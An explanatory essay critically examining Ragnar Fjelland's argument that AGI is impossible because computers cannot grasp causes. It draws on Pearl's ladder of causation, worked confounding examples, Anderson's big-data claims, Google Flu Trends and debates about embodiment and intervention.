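# Ragnar Fjelland on causal reasoning, Judea Pearl and the limits of big data AI

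## Fjelland's 2020 paper and Pearl's ladder of causation

Ragnar Fjelland (born 1947) is a Norwegian physicist and philosopher who holds that nobody will ever build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the generality of human intelligence. One of his arguments is that humanlike intelligence needs causal knowledge, and that computers can find patterns in data but cannot handle causes. He takes part of this argument from Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award for work on probabilistic and causal reasoning. Pearl agrees that finding patterns is not enough, but he thinks engineers can build machines that reason about causes, and he has spent decades on the mathematics for it.

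Fjelland earned a master's degree in structural physics in 1972 and the equivalent of a doctorate in philosophy in 1975, according to the University of Bergen's staff page *Ragnar Fjelland*. He was professor of theory of science at Bergen from 1993 to 2014 and is now emeritus.

In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) revives an argument that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus first made against AI research in the 1960s. Dreyfus held that much human knowledge is tacit: people have it but cannot state it, as cyclists keep their balance without knowing what rule they follow. He argued that nobody can write such knowledge into a program, and that a computer cannot acquire it any other way because it has no body, childhood or culture. Neural networks seem to answer this argument, because they learn from examples and need no explicit rules. Fjelland discusses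 the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz computer Watson and the Go program AlphaGo, and grants that AlphaGo handles a kind of tacit knowledge. However, he classes all three as "artificial narrow intelligence", AI for specific tasks, and does not consider advances in narrow AI to be advances towards AGI.

Fjelland makes a short argument about causality in the second half of the paper, after criticizing big data, by which he means applying mathematical methods to huge amounts of data to find correlations and infer probabilities. He argues that causal knowledge is an important part of humanlike intelligence, and that answering causal questions requires the ability to intervene in the world, that is, to change something and see what follows. Computers cannot intervene, he says, so they cannot handle causality. He treats this as one case of a wider claim, that computers are not in the world, and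 concludes at the end of the paper that Dreyfus's arguments still hold.

### What Fjelland takes from *The Book of Why*

Pearl and the mathematics writer Dana Mackenzie published *The Book of Why*, a popular account of causal reasoning, in 2018. Fjelland uses three things from it. One is the "mini-Turing test", a test of whether a machine can answer causal questions. Another is the remark that learning programs, deep neural networks included, operate "almost entirely in an associative mode", just as they did thirty years earlier. The last is a question, "What happens if I do ...?", which he presents as the precondition for a leap in human imagination tens of thousands of years ago. (He also borrows a little history, such as the statistician Karl Pearson's view that causes have no place in science.)

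This list omits the central idea of *The Book of Why*, Pearl's "ladder of causation", which ranks causal questions on three rungs. Fjelland never names the ladder in his 2020 paper, nor does he use the word "counterfactual", although counterfactuals are the top rung. Both the book and the paper discuss the lion man, a prehistoric ivory figure with a human body and a lion's head. Pearl and Mackenzie treat it as an emblem of the third rung, the ability to imagine what does not exist, while Fjelland ties it to "What happens if I do ...?", a second-rung question. His argument needs only the step from watching to acting, which the ladder explains more exactly than his paper does.

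### Seeing, doing and imagining

The bottom rung is association, a statistical link between things that people observe together. A shop manager may want to know how likely customers who buy toothpaste are to buy dental floss too. The manager finds everyone in the records who bought toothpaste and calculates what share of them also bought floss. Pearl writes this as P(Y|X), the probability of Y given that we see X.

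The second rung is intervention, which means setting something to a chosen value and seeing what follows. An example is asking what happens to floss sales if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste. The probability of Y given that we *make* X happen is written P(Y|do(X)). It can differ greatly from P(Y|X), the probability of Y given that we observe X. Smoke on the horizon is good evidence of a fire, but smoke we make with a stage machine is not.

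The third rung consists of counterfactuals, which are questions about what would have happened had a past fact been different. Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, gives the example of asking what Joe, who has two years of college and a certain salary, would be earning had he finished college. The notation is P(y<sub>x</sub>|x′,y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that in fact X was x′ and Y was y′. Someone who can answer counterfactual questions can also answer those on the lower rungs, but the reverse is not true.

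### One sales record, two answers

Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, tell the story of a drugstore that leaves its pricing to a learning program called Charlie. Charlie finds in the store's records that changes in the price of toothpaste have not correlated with sales, and recommends a higher price. A month later, sales have dropped. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers had never had a cheaper shop to go to.

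An example with invented numbers shows what went wrong. Suppose the shop has records for 200 weeks and has marked each week's sales as good or bad.

| Invented data | Own price high | Own price low |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' prices high (100 weeks) | 48 good weeks of 80 (60%) | 18 good weeks of 20 (90%) |
| Rivals' prices low (100 weeks) | 2 good weeks of 20 (10%) | 32 good weeks of 80 (40%) |
| All 200 weeks | 50 good weeks of 100 (50%) | 50 good weeks of 100 (50%) |

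Half the weeks are good at either price, so P(good|high) and P(good|low) are both 50%. Anyone who looks only at the shop's own price will therefore find no association with sales, which is the correct answer on the first rung.

Now suppose that rivals' prices influence the shop's price, as in the story of Charlie, and that they influence sales as well. They are then a confounder, a common cause of two things that makes their association differ from the effect of one on the other. In the records a high price at the shop mostly coincides with high prices elsewhere, which hides the damage it does. If the shop sets its price by decree, that coincidence ends, and rivals will be expensive in half the weeks whatever the shop does. So the manager should take the success rate for each state of the rivals' prices and weight it by how common that state is overall:

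P(good|do(high)) = 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

P(good|do(low)) = 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%

Pearl gives this formula, with gender as the confounder instead of rivals' prices, for estimating from non-experimental data how a drug affects recovery. A high price is a bad idea because it gives the shop 30 fewer good weeks in every hundred.

But the shop might be the market leader. Suppose its price influences its rivals' prices, and nothing else influences both its price and its sales. When it sets a high price, rivals also charge a high price in 80% of weeks, and the chance of a good week is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. When it sets a low price, rivals charge a high price in 20% of weeks, and the chance is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%, so the manager can charge either price and sell equally well.

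The two cases differ only in the direction of one arrow, from rivals to shop or from shop to rivals, and every number in the table is the same in both. Two thousand or even two million weeks of the same kind of record would make the percentages more precise but would not show which direction is correct. The manager could find out by setting prices at random for a while, or by learning how the rivals make their decisions.

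In the book, Pearl and Mackenzie give a similar pair of cases, using the same figures on a drug and heart attacks for both. If the third variable in the table is the patients' gender, which influences who takes the drug, the analyst should look at men and women separately and then average the results. The drug then raises the rate of heart attacks from 17.5% to 23.75%. If the third variable is blood pressure after treatment, which the drug is supposed to lower, the analyst should pool the figures, and the conclusion changes.

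Fjelland defines a probabilistic cause as one that makes the effect more frequent, and writes this as P(E|C) > P(E|not-C). He sees a difficulty and adds that researchers must compare groups that are alike in everything else. But the formula itself belongs on the first rung of Pearl's ladder. Applied to the invented records, it implies that price has no influence on sales, even where a high price nearly halves the number of good weeks. Pearl and Mackenzie trace decades of failed philosophical definitions of causation to this same mistake of expressing "raises the probability" with an ordinary conditional probability instead of the do-operator.

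### The firing squad

Pearl and Mackenzie explain the third rung with a story about an execution. A court orders the execution, a captain passes on the order, and two soldiers, A and B, fire. Both are obedient and accurate, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. A causal diagram of the story has arrows from the court to the captain, from the captain to each soldier, and from each soldier to the prisoner's death.

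Someone who sees A fire can infer by association that B also fired, since A fires only on the captain's signal and B hears the same signal. Now suppose that A decides to shoot without waiting for the signal. To work out what follows, one deletes the arrow from the captain to A, sets "A fires" to true and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged. The prisoner dies, but there is no longer any reason to think that B fired.

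The counterfactual question is whether the prisoner, who is already dead, would be alive if A had held fire. To answer it, one first infers from the death that the court gave the order, the captain signalled and both soldiers shot. One then keeps that history, but cuts the arrow into A, sets "A fires" to false and works out what follows. B still shoots and the prisoner still dies. A reporter who attended hundreds of executions could not get this answer from the records, because he would see only cases where the order, the signal, both shots and the death all occur, and cases where none of them do.

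Everything in the firing squad example is certain. When chance plays a part, the three rungs can give very different pictures of the same situation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and doctors mostly give a drug to people with a symptom that only resistant patients show. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if a health official made everyone take it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody took it, 40% would. The third rung shows why the doctors were still right. About 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while about 90% of the untreated patients who survived would have died with it.

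### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues proved Pearl's claim that the rungs are distinct, in a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. The theorem covers causal models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops (nothing is its own cause by way of its effects). For almost any such model, even complete knowledge of one rung leaves some questions on a higher rung open, because another model agrees with it on that rung and any below it but disagrees higher up.

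"Almost any" here means that a model drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over the possible models, has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist. For example, if X is a fair coin flip and Y copies X, then observation and experiment together determine every counterfactual.

Associations alone never determine what an intervention would do. For any model in which one variable influences another, one can construct a rival model that gives exactly the same frequencies in the data, but in which a single hidden factor sets all the variables at once. In the rival model, changing one variable by hand would not affect the others. The same result appears in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), with the summary that "correlation never implies causation absent assumptions".

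Answering a second-rung question requires knowledge from the second rung or above, but that knowledge can be an assumption as well as an experiment. In the price example, assuming that rivals' prices influence ours was enough. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference, and much of their chapter is about when such inferences succeed. The theorem therefore gives Fjelland good support against anyone who hopes to infer causes from correlations alone. It doesn't support the claim that computers cannot handle causes, since a person with only the sales table could not answer the question either.

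The theorem applies only to machines that have nothing beyond first-rung information. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, counts virtually all current language models as such machines. This is a further premise and needs its own defence.

### Pearl's conclusion and the mini-Turing test

In 2018 Pearl and Mackenzie put the learning programs of the day on the bottom rung, along with most animals. An owl can predict where a rat will run without knowing why it runs there. In a similar way, they say, a deep network fits a very complicated function to a stream of observations. They limited this judgement to systems with only observational data and no causal model, and made an exception for closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess. Pearl revised the 2018 placement in 2023, with language models in mind.

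Pearl holds that a machine can climb the ladder of causation if it is given a causal model. He describes an "inference engine" that takes in causal assumptions, a question and some data. It first works out whether the assumptions allow an answer. If they do, it produces a recipe for computing the answer from the data, and if they do not, it stops and reports failure. Sometimes the recipe calls for no experiment. The 35% and 65% for the shop, for example, came from old records plus one assumption about who follows whom. This counts against the middle step of Fjelland's argument, because the machine can do the calculation without acting in the world, even though somebody may have had to act to learn which way the causal arrow points.

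The mini-Turing test divides the work in the same way. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. In Pearl and Mackenzie's version, someone encodes a simple story, such as that of the firing squad, on a machine and checks whether it answers causal questions about the story as a person would. The test is "mini" because it covers only causal reasoning, leaving out vision and language, and because the machine receives the story already encoded in any convenient form, so it need not have learned any of it from experience. Pearl argues that we must work out how to represent causal knowledge before asking how to acquire it, since a robot that interacts with the world but has no format for storing what it finds will learn nothing lasting.

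Pearl and Mackenzie think a machine could not pass the test by looking up stored answers. Ten yes-or-no variables allow about 30 million possible questions, so a machine that does well must have a compact representation and a procedure for getting answers out of it. A causal diagram is such a representation, and in their view programs that use one already pass the test.

Fjelland explains the "mini" only by the restriction to causal relations and leaves out the ready-made encoding. He also credits Pearl and Mackenzie with showing that computers cannot pass the test, but they say this only of *learning programs without a causal model*. By their rules, a desktop computer with a five-variable diagram of the firing squad passes, even though it has never intervened in anything.

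Fjelland could reply that the mini-Turing test is too easy, since the person who drew the diagram did the hard part. Pearl and Mackenzie themselves call getting machines to acquire causal knowledge a major unsolved challenge, and they expect the solution to combine experiment, passive observation and help from programmers. Fjelland's claim that computers are not in the world is best read as a claim about that challenge, which the mini-Turing test excludes by design.

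## Chris Anderson's claim that correlation is enough, and Fjelland's answer

Fjelland's argument assumes that causal knowledge is worth having, which Chris Anderson (2008) denied in *The End of Theory*. Anderson, then editor-in-chief of the technology magazine *Wired*, thought scientists had relied on models only because they had no other way to make sense of the world. They would imagine a mechanism, derive a prediction from it and run a test. With enough data, he argued, they could skip the mechanism and let algorithms look for patterns. His slogan was "Correlation is enough", where correlation means much the same as association.

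Most of Anderson's evidence came from Google. The company ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, and nobody had to know why one page was better than another. It translated between languages without "knowing" them, and matched advertisements to pages without assumptions about either. From science he took the example of the geneticist Craig Venter, who began sequencing DNA in bulk from the ocean in 2003 and from the air in 2005, and discovered thousands of unknown species of bacteria and other organisms. Venter could not say what they looked like or how they lived. He had only sequences that matched no others in the database. When a sequence partly resembled a known one, he could guess something about the organism, such as that it lived on sunlight.

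These were real successes, and some came in fields where theory had done badly. Researchers had tried for decades to teach computers the rules of translation, with poor results, before statistical methods did better. Anderson's case is strongest for subjects like translation. If a subject is too complicated for any theory a person could write down, and people only want a good guess about the next case, insisting on a mechanism adds work with no obvious benefit.

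Anderson was less convincing about why scientists distrust correlations. He said a correlation might be a coincidence, and more data does solve that problem. But *The End of Theory?*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, pointed out that coincidence is not the main problem. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may make them strong. Or people in poor health may dislike spinach, perhaps because it harms them, or some syndrome may cause both the weakness and the dislike. Each possibility calls for different advice, and a bigger survey of the same kind would not show which is true.

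### A remark that Norvig says he never made

Anderson supported his case with a remark by Peter Norvig, then Google's research director: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." The remark was supposedly an update of the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful.

Norvig, in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, calls the sentence silly and denies having said it. *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him about a similar one before publication. He replied that he had quoted Box's original, and that his point was that a computer might quickly learn a model from data, saving a person the hard work of devising one. The magazine printed the invented version anyway. Norvig also writes that when he asked Anderson about the article later that summer, Anderson answered, "I was going for a reaction."

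Norvig himself thinks that theory is taking new forms. He gives the example of a spelling corrector that learns from data. Its designers still assume that small slips are more likely than large ones and that word frequencies stay stable over time. Even someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times, gets 513 heads and expects about half heads in future assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold has no influence on the coin.

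This refutes the idea that science can do without models, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that science can often do without causes, since a spelling corrector can work well without any explanation of why people misspell. Fjelland mainly disputes the second idea.

The physicist Sean Carroll (2008), in *What Good is a Theory?*, made a different objection, that Anderson had forgotten what science is for. Johannes Kepler found three simple regularities in a large collection of planetary observations. Isaac Newton later derived these and much else from his laws of motion and gravitation, which Carroll counts as progress because it let people understand what was going on. That understanding may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the planets, but Newton's theory also covers cases for which no record exists, such as the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway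 to Mars.

### "What, not why"

In *Big Data* (2013), Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance, and the journalist Kenneth Cukier make a milder and more defensible claim than Anderson's. They say that big data is about "what, not why", and that knowing what is good enough for many everyday needs. They think causality has been "knocked off its pedestal" but not discarded. In their view, people will still need controlled experiments for some purposes, such as designing a critical aircraft part, and correlations can show where to look for causes. They also grant that big data itself rests on theories from statistics and computer science. According to Fjelland, who quotes their book, they report that Anderson "quickly backpedaled away from his bolder claims".

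The two writers give good examples in *The Rise of Big Data*, an essay adapted from the book. New York City received 25,000 complaints a year about overcrowded buildings, which are prone to fire, and had 200 inspectors. Analysts in the mayor's office combined records on 900,000 buildings, including unpaid taxes, ambulance visits and complaints about rats, and compared them with five years of fire records. Inspectors had been ordering people out of the building in 13% of their visits. When they used the new system to decide where to go first, the figure rose to 70%.

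The city found that buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had fewer severe fires. An inspector choosing between two addresses can use this correlation without knowing the reason for it. But a mayor who made every landlord apply for a brickwork permit would probably prevent no fires, because the permit is more likely a sign that the owner looks after the building.

### Fjelland's steps

Fjelland presents the claim that causes are dispensable as an old one. He attributes it to Karl Pearson, a founder of modern statistics who wanted correlation to replace causation in science at the end of the nineteenth century, and to the philosopher Bertrand Russell soon after. He begins his answer to Anderson by pointing out that people want to know about causes, for instance whether greenhouse gases from human activity are warming the planet or whether the warming is natural variation.

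Fjelland adds that most correlations are not causal. The price of petrol has risen with his age, for example, but neither caused the other. To find the correlations that are causal, he uses the "method of difference" of the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill. This method compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not, where the two are alike in every circumstance but one. That circumstance is the cause, part of the cause, or the effect.

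Mill's rule leaves open which of these it is, and Fjelland explains why. Correlation is symmetrical, so if A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, but causation runs one way. To find the direction, we need the further idea that a cause *brings about* its effect, which suggests removing the supposed cause to see whether the effect disappears.

Many smokers never get lung cancer, so he also needs causes that do not always produce their effects. This is where his formula for a probabilistic cause comes in, P(E|C) > P(E|not-C), with the warning that "although this looks straightforward, it is not." It is even less straightforward than he suggests. Like other first-rung statements, the formula has the very symmetry he has just complained about. Both P(E|C) > P(E|not-C) and P(C|E) > P(C|not-E) amount to the single condition that C and E occur together more often than they would by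 chance:

P(C and E) > P(C) × P(E)

By this definition, whenever smoking is a "probabilistic cause" of cancer, cancer is also a probabilistic cause of smoking. For example, if 30 of 300 smokers and 7 of 700 non-smokers have lung cancer, the cancer rate is 10% among smokers and 1% among non-smokers. In the same group, 81% of the people with cancer smoke, compared with 28% of those without it.

This symmetry was useful in the smoking research Fjelland describes, although he does not make the connection. The ideal study would have taken two similar groups, had one of them smoke and waited for decades, which was too long if cigarettes were as dangerous as people feared. Researchers instead took people with lung cancer and people without it, and asked how many in each group had smoked. Because the inequality holds in both directions, they could also tell from the answer whether cancer was more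 frequent among smokers.

A correlation cannot show that everything else is equal, which Fjelland calls the main criterion for causation. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might dispose people both to smoke and to develop cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a gene that explained the whole difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Few people found that believable. The researchers reached their causal conclusion by combining correlations with some judgement about what kinds of gene there might be.

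Fjelland does not object to this, and he accepts that correlations are sometimes the only way to find a cause. But he rejects giving up on causes altogether, and he is plainly right to reject Anderson's slogan.

### Google Flu Trends

Fjelland's main evidence that correlations fail in practice is Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts visits to doctors for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive a week or two late. From the 50 million most common search terms between 2003 and 2008, Google's researchers selected 45 whose use had risen and fallen with the CDC's figures. They used these terms to estimate flu levels almost immediately.

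Google's developers had only 1,152 CDC data points to match against 50 million search terms, so some terms would fit by accident or because they follow the seasons. Searches about high school basketball fitted well because the season falls in winter, and the developers removed them by hand. Fjelland repeats the verdict that the first version was part flu detector and part winter detector. That version completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which did not come in winter, yet Fjelland also retells Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier's story that Google's method came just in time to help.

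The famous overestimates came later, from Google's 2009 revision. In the 2011–12 season its estimates were more than 50% too high, and the next winter they reached more than double the CDC's figure. From August 2011 they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The winter detector is therefore not a good explanation of the failure Fjelland describes. A likelier one is that Google had changed its search engine, which began to suggest related searches and offer possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms, so that more people searched for flu treatments without more people having flu. The old correlation had depended on how the search engine worked before those changes.

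This supports Fjelland in one way, since a forecaster who ignores the process that produces the data will not notice when that process changes. But Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, improved the estimates without a causal theory. They corrected each one with a statistical model that used the previous three weeks of Google's and the CDC's figures. This cut the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when Flu Trends had done very badly. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the provisional figures the CDC had at the time, and adding them improved most forecasts up to four weeks ahead. So the failure of Flu Trends is good evidence against using one set of correlations without checking it, but it gives rather weak support to the broader claim that correlations are not enough for prediction.

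### Cholera and huskies

Two of Fjelland's other examples also differ from the original accounts. He illustrates the removal of a cause with the physician John Snow's work on cholera in London. He gives the deaths per 10,000 houses as 315 for those supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, 37 for those supplied by the Lambeth Company and 59 for the rest of London. He then says the epidemic ended after Snow sealed a contaminated pump.

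*Locating disease spread*, a modern account of Snow's work, shows that these were two separate investigations. The figures come mainly from south London and cover the seven weeks up to 26 August 1854. The pump stood in Broad Street, in Soho, north of the river, where the outbreak began on the night of 31 August. Snow persuaded the parish authorities to remove the handle, and they did so on 8 September. By then new fatal attacks had fallen from 143 a day to 12, and most residents of the worst-hit streets had fled. Snow thought it impossible to decide whether the well was still dangerous when the handle was removed. South of the river the epidemic continued, with 524 deaths in Southwark and Vauxhall houses in the week ending 16 September.

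The pump is thus a poor example of an effect that disappears with its cause. The water companies are a much better example of causal reasoning, though of a different kind. Lambeth had moved its intake upstream, away from London's sewage, while its rival still drew water at Battersea. Both companies' pipes ran down the same streets in a large part of south London, and neighbours often had different suppliers, usually without knowing it. Snow saw that this was a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than a researcher sort similar people into different conditions. He went from house to house to find out who supplied the water, and tested it for salt where residents did not know.

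Fjelland's answer to Anderson still holds after this correction and is arguably stronger. A table of deaths could not show that the comparison was fair. To judge that, Snow had to know about the pipes, the sewage and the people in the houses. The correction fits less well with Fjelland's further claim that causal knowledge requires intervention, because Snow did not decide who drank which water.

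The other example is a program that, according to Fjelland, told wolves from huskies with "an astonishing 90% accuracy" until its makers discovered that it was detecting snow. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, however, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) say they made the program bad on purpose, to find out whether people would notice. They trained it on 20 pictures, picked by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Their description of the experiment does not give the 90% figure. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the program at first, and only 3 did after seeing which parts of each picture had driven its answer.

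The husky program therefore shows what can go wrong, but not that it happens without someone arranging it. Another experiment in the same paper would have given Fjelland evidence that it does. A program learned to tell online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and got 94% right on further messages from the same collection. It got only 57% right on web pages about the same two subjects, little better than guessing, because it had relied on clues that nobody had planted, such as authors' names and message headers.

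### Where Anderson's side is strongest

Both the brickwork permits and the spinach suggest where Fjelland's answer applies. It holds for anyone who wants to change something. It has much less force when people want only to predict, and when their predictions do not disturb what they are predicting. (Police who use crime records to decide where to patrol, another of Fjelland's examples, are a mixed case, because patrols affect both crime and which crimes the police record.)

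Hurricane forecasting is close to a pure case of prediction. Boarding up windows does not change a storm's path, so the forecaster needs only the probability of each possible path, given the current state of the atmosphere. The US National Hurricane Center has worked with Google DeepMind's AI model since 2025, and in that year's Atlantic season the model predicted storm paths better than the leading traditional models.

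Traditional forecasting models solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. A neural network like Google DeepMind's learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, which is close to what Anderson had in mind. But the data it learns from depend partly on physics. DeepMind said it had trained the cyclone model it introduced in 2025 on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones and on a reconstruction of past global weather. Weather agencies make such reconstructions by running a physics-based model and correcting it with observations, so the physics fills in where nobody took measurements. They estimate today's weather, from which each forecast starts, in much the same way.

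Anderson might answer that enough instruments would make the physics unnecessary. That may be true of future weather, but nobody can go back and measure the air over the mid-Atlantic in 1985. For now, the hurricane model is good evidence that a forecaster can work without writing down a theory of storms, but it provides little evidence that such forecasts would be possible if nobody had discovered the theory.

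Better forecasts alone would not tell anyone how to weaken a hurricane either. Between 1962 and 1983, the US government's Project Stormfury tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them with silver iodide dropped from aircraft. Winds fell in some of the seeded storms, but researchers later saw the same kind of weakening in unseeded storms. Today's forecasts would have given them a better idea of what each storm would do without seeding. To learn what silver iodide does, they would still have had to seed some storms and not others, or understand ice and wind well enough to work it out.

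## Why Fjelland thinks a causal model is not enough

Pearl and Fjelland agree that a program which only finds correlations lacks something people have, but they disagree about what it is. Pearl and Mackenzie think it is a model of reality, and illustrate this with early humans planning a mammoth hunt. The hunters have a rough idea of how success depends on their numbers and the weather. To decide whether to bring a ninth hunter, they imagine nine hunters instead of eight, keep everything else the same, and consider how much their chances improve.

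Fjelland departs from Pearl here, replying that "nobody can have a model of reality", since any model shows only simplified aspects of it. He says the real problem is that computers are not in the world, because they have no bodies.

The reply is weak if taken literally, because Pearl only requires a model to include what matters to the question, not to be complete. The hunters' model leaves out nearly everything about mammoths, but they can still use it to decide whether to bring a ninth hunter.

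People also rely on simplified models, but they live in the situations their models describe, so they can notice when a model has left out something important. Fjelland illustrates this with an example from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients with nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a fear that people are watching them and will hurt them. He does his best, but they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in Buchenwald and his patients are prisoners. A model that covered only symptoms and treatments would leave out the main cause of their misery, and more data from the consulting room would not help.

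Fjelland says we can understand these patients, at least to some degree, because we are in the world too. He means the everyday world, in which people grow up, use things and deal with each other, not the abstract world of mathematical science. But Roszak's readers understand the story as soon as they read one more sentence, and very few of them have been in a concentration camp. Fjelland could answer that they have at least been frightened or trapped. Perhaps readers need some experience of this kind, but the example does not show how much they need or whether they have to get it through a body.

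### The argument in steps

Fjelland does not number his premises, but his argument about causality amounts to this:

1. Humanlike intelligence requires causal knowledge.
2. Causal knowledge requires the ability to intervene in the world.
3. Computers cannot intervene in the world, because they are not in it.
4. Therefore computers cannot have humanlike intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Pearl accepts the first premise, and it is hard to see how anyone could plan a hunt or treat a patient without some idea of the consequences. The other two premises are much more doubtful.

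### Does causal knowledge require intervention?

Fjelland defends this premise in his answer to Bertrand Russell. Russell argued in 1912 that when bodies move under their mutual gravity, nothing can be called a cause or an effect. There is "merely a formula", which gives the bodies' positions at any time and works equally well forwards and backwards in time. Fjelland answers that Russell took the finished theory for granted and forgot how physicists arrive at theories. Physics is an experimental science, and experimenters must move around, handle instruments, read scales and talk to other physicists. Fjelland cites *The Truth of Science* (1997), in which the physicist Roger Newton describes an experimenter as "jiggling one part of Nature and watching how other parts respond". Newton adds that it is important for A "to be under our control" if we want to find out whether A causes B.

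This is a good answer to Russell. A formula connecting two quantities does not show which one we could use to change the other, but we can find out by setting one and watching the other. Still, Fjelland's argument requires control to be indispensable, and Newton says only that it is important.

Gravity itself is a counterexample, because the moon's pull causes the tides and nobody has ever moved the moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a survey of theories that define causes as means of changing their effects, adds that perhaps nobody could move it without also affecting the tides in another way, since any mass large enough to shift the moon might act on them directly. But we can use the theory of gravity to work out what the tides would be like if the moon's pull were weaker. The philosopher James Woodward argues that this is enough to justify the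 causal claim.

For Woodward and Pearl, a change in a suspected cause counts as an intervention if it is independent of other influences on the outcome and affects the outcome only through that cause. It does not have to be made by a human being. A natural process can meet these conditions, as the layout of the water pipes did in Snow's natural experiment.

A free human action, however, can fail to meet it. Suppose someone sets a barometer's needle by hand, but always checks the air pressure first and matches the needle to it. The needle will still predict storms, although moving it does nothing to the weather. An experimenter can avoid this mistake by letting a random device choose the setting, and the experiment is more trustworthy because no person chose it.

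Fjelland's own examples also count against the premise. We cannot compare our Earth with one without greenhouse gas emissions, and the smoking researchers had to rely on correlations. The shop also did not need an experiment once it had a causal model of its prices.

Fjelland's best reply is that somebody must have intervened somewhere. Physicists measured in laboratories how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and whoever drew the causal model of the shop had probably bought and sold things. This is plausible, but it means that one person can intervene and another can have the knowledge. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer learned it from someone else and have never run a trial. Pearl and Mackenzie point out that children also get part of their causal knowledge from parents and peers. If people can have causal knowledge second-hand, Fjelland needs to explain why computers cannot.

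One possible reason is that people can understand what others tell them about causes only if they have at some time acted themselves. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price hold that we all have direct experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and that this experience gives us the idea of bringing something about. Someone who had never done anything might hear "smoking causes cancer" and learn only that smoking and cancer go together. Fjelland does not use this argument in his 2020 paper, but it fits his emphasis on bodies and childhood better than the appeal to laboratories does.

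Menzies and Price then have to explain how we understand causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They say the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. The encyclopedia's objection is that a model is relevant only if the same causes operate in it as in the earthquake, so we need the idea of a cause to recognise the resemblance. Even if people get that idea from acting, there may be other ways to get it.

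### Can computers intervene?

Pearl and Mackenzie point out that companies such as Facebook constantly run experiments on their users. A program can randomly choose which visitors see which version of a page and record what they do next. This is an intervention by the definition above, and a well-designed one. A program that controls a robot arm can push a cup and record where it goes with a camera. If intervening means changing something and seeing what follows, computers can intervene, and they already could when Fjelland wrote his paper.

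Fjelland might reply that the company's staff intervene and that the program is their instrument, like a chemist's pipette. People decided what to test and what would count as success. He similarly writes that big data do not "speak for themselves", because people select them, usually with some model in mind, and in the end they consist of numbers. The reply about instruments applies to most of the examples so far, since a programmer also drew the causal diagram and an engineer decided what the robot arm should try.

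This is Fjelland's best reply, but it changes the premise to the claim that people make the important choices for computers. That was largely true in 2020, but how many of those choices a program makes for itself is a factual question whose answer can change from year to year. Fjelland says that AGI is impossible in principle, and he can't establish that from how people and programs divided the work when he was writing.

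He could also deny that a robot is in the world in the sense that matters. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) offers an argument he could use, drawn from the philosopher John Searle and recent work by Alexander Lerchner. A robot's sensors turn light or heat into voltages, and a converter that somebody else calibrated turns the voltages into numbers. The program calculates with these numbers, and motors turn the results into movement. Adding a camera and arms therefore gives the program more numbers, but no understanding of what they stand for.

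If this is right, however, giving a computer a body would not solve the problem, and Fjelland was wrong to say that the problem is the lack of one. Bishop and Nasuto blame computation itself. They think consciousness depends on physical processes like those of metabolism, and they leave open whether an artificial system could have such processes. Their argument is also about consciousness and meaning, and a robot could find out which lever opens a door without being conscious of anything.

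Other writers deny that a machine needs a body. Chehreghani (2022), in *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence*, answers Fjelland's paper among others. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or an object. A program learns these lists so that related things get similar numbers. Chehreghani proposes that a machine could live in a world made of embeddings, where every object, including the machine, has a kind of body. It would know that water flows downward because the embeddings of "water" and "downward" are close together. This is a poor answer to Fjelland, because closeness is as symmetrical as correlation. The machine could not learn from closeness what would happen to the water if someone built a dam.

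A better answer, given in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026), is that a system can pursue goals and make changes in a digital environment without a body. The paper concedes that AI will probably arise *first* from embodiment, because a consistent simulated world is hard to build. It also allows that physical intuition may require a body, but denies that intelligence requires physical intuition.

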